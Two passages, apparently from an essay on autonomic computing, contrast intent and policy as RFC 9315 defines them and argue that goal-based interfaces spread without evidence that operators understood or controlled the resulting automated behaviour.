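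Network engineers use separate terms for outcomes and rules. The Internet Research Task Force's RFC 9315 (2022) defines "intent" as a set of goals a network should meet and outcomes it should deliver, without specifying how to achieve them. It reserves "policy" for rules, often of the event-condition-action kind. In these terms, the operator's 30 ms limit is an intent and Rule A is a policy. The definition of intent also excludes mixed instructions such as "respond within 30 ms, but never move more than one server at a time", which restrict the method as well as the outcome. Autoscaler users routinely add such restrictions.

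The spread of goals and importance levels is weak evidence that they give operators control. Tivoli's breach probabilities survived because two products had different release dates. Service contracts already contain thresholds, so a form that asks for one is easy to sell and fill in. Few researchers checked whether operators understood what happened after they filled it in. In a 2011 keynote for IBM, Kephart sorted a decade of papers on autonomic computing by topic and found that the study of human interaction, never common, "became extinct in 2006", the year Das and his colleagues reported that utility-based allocation was commercially viable.
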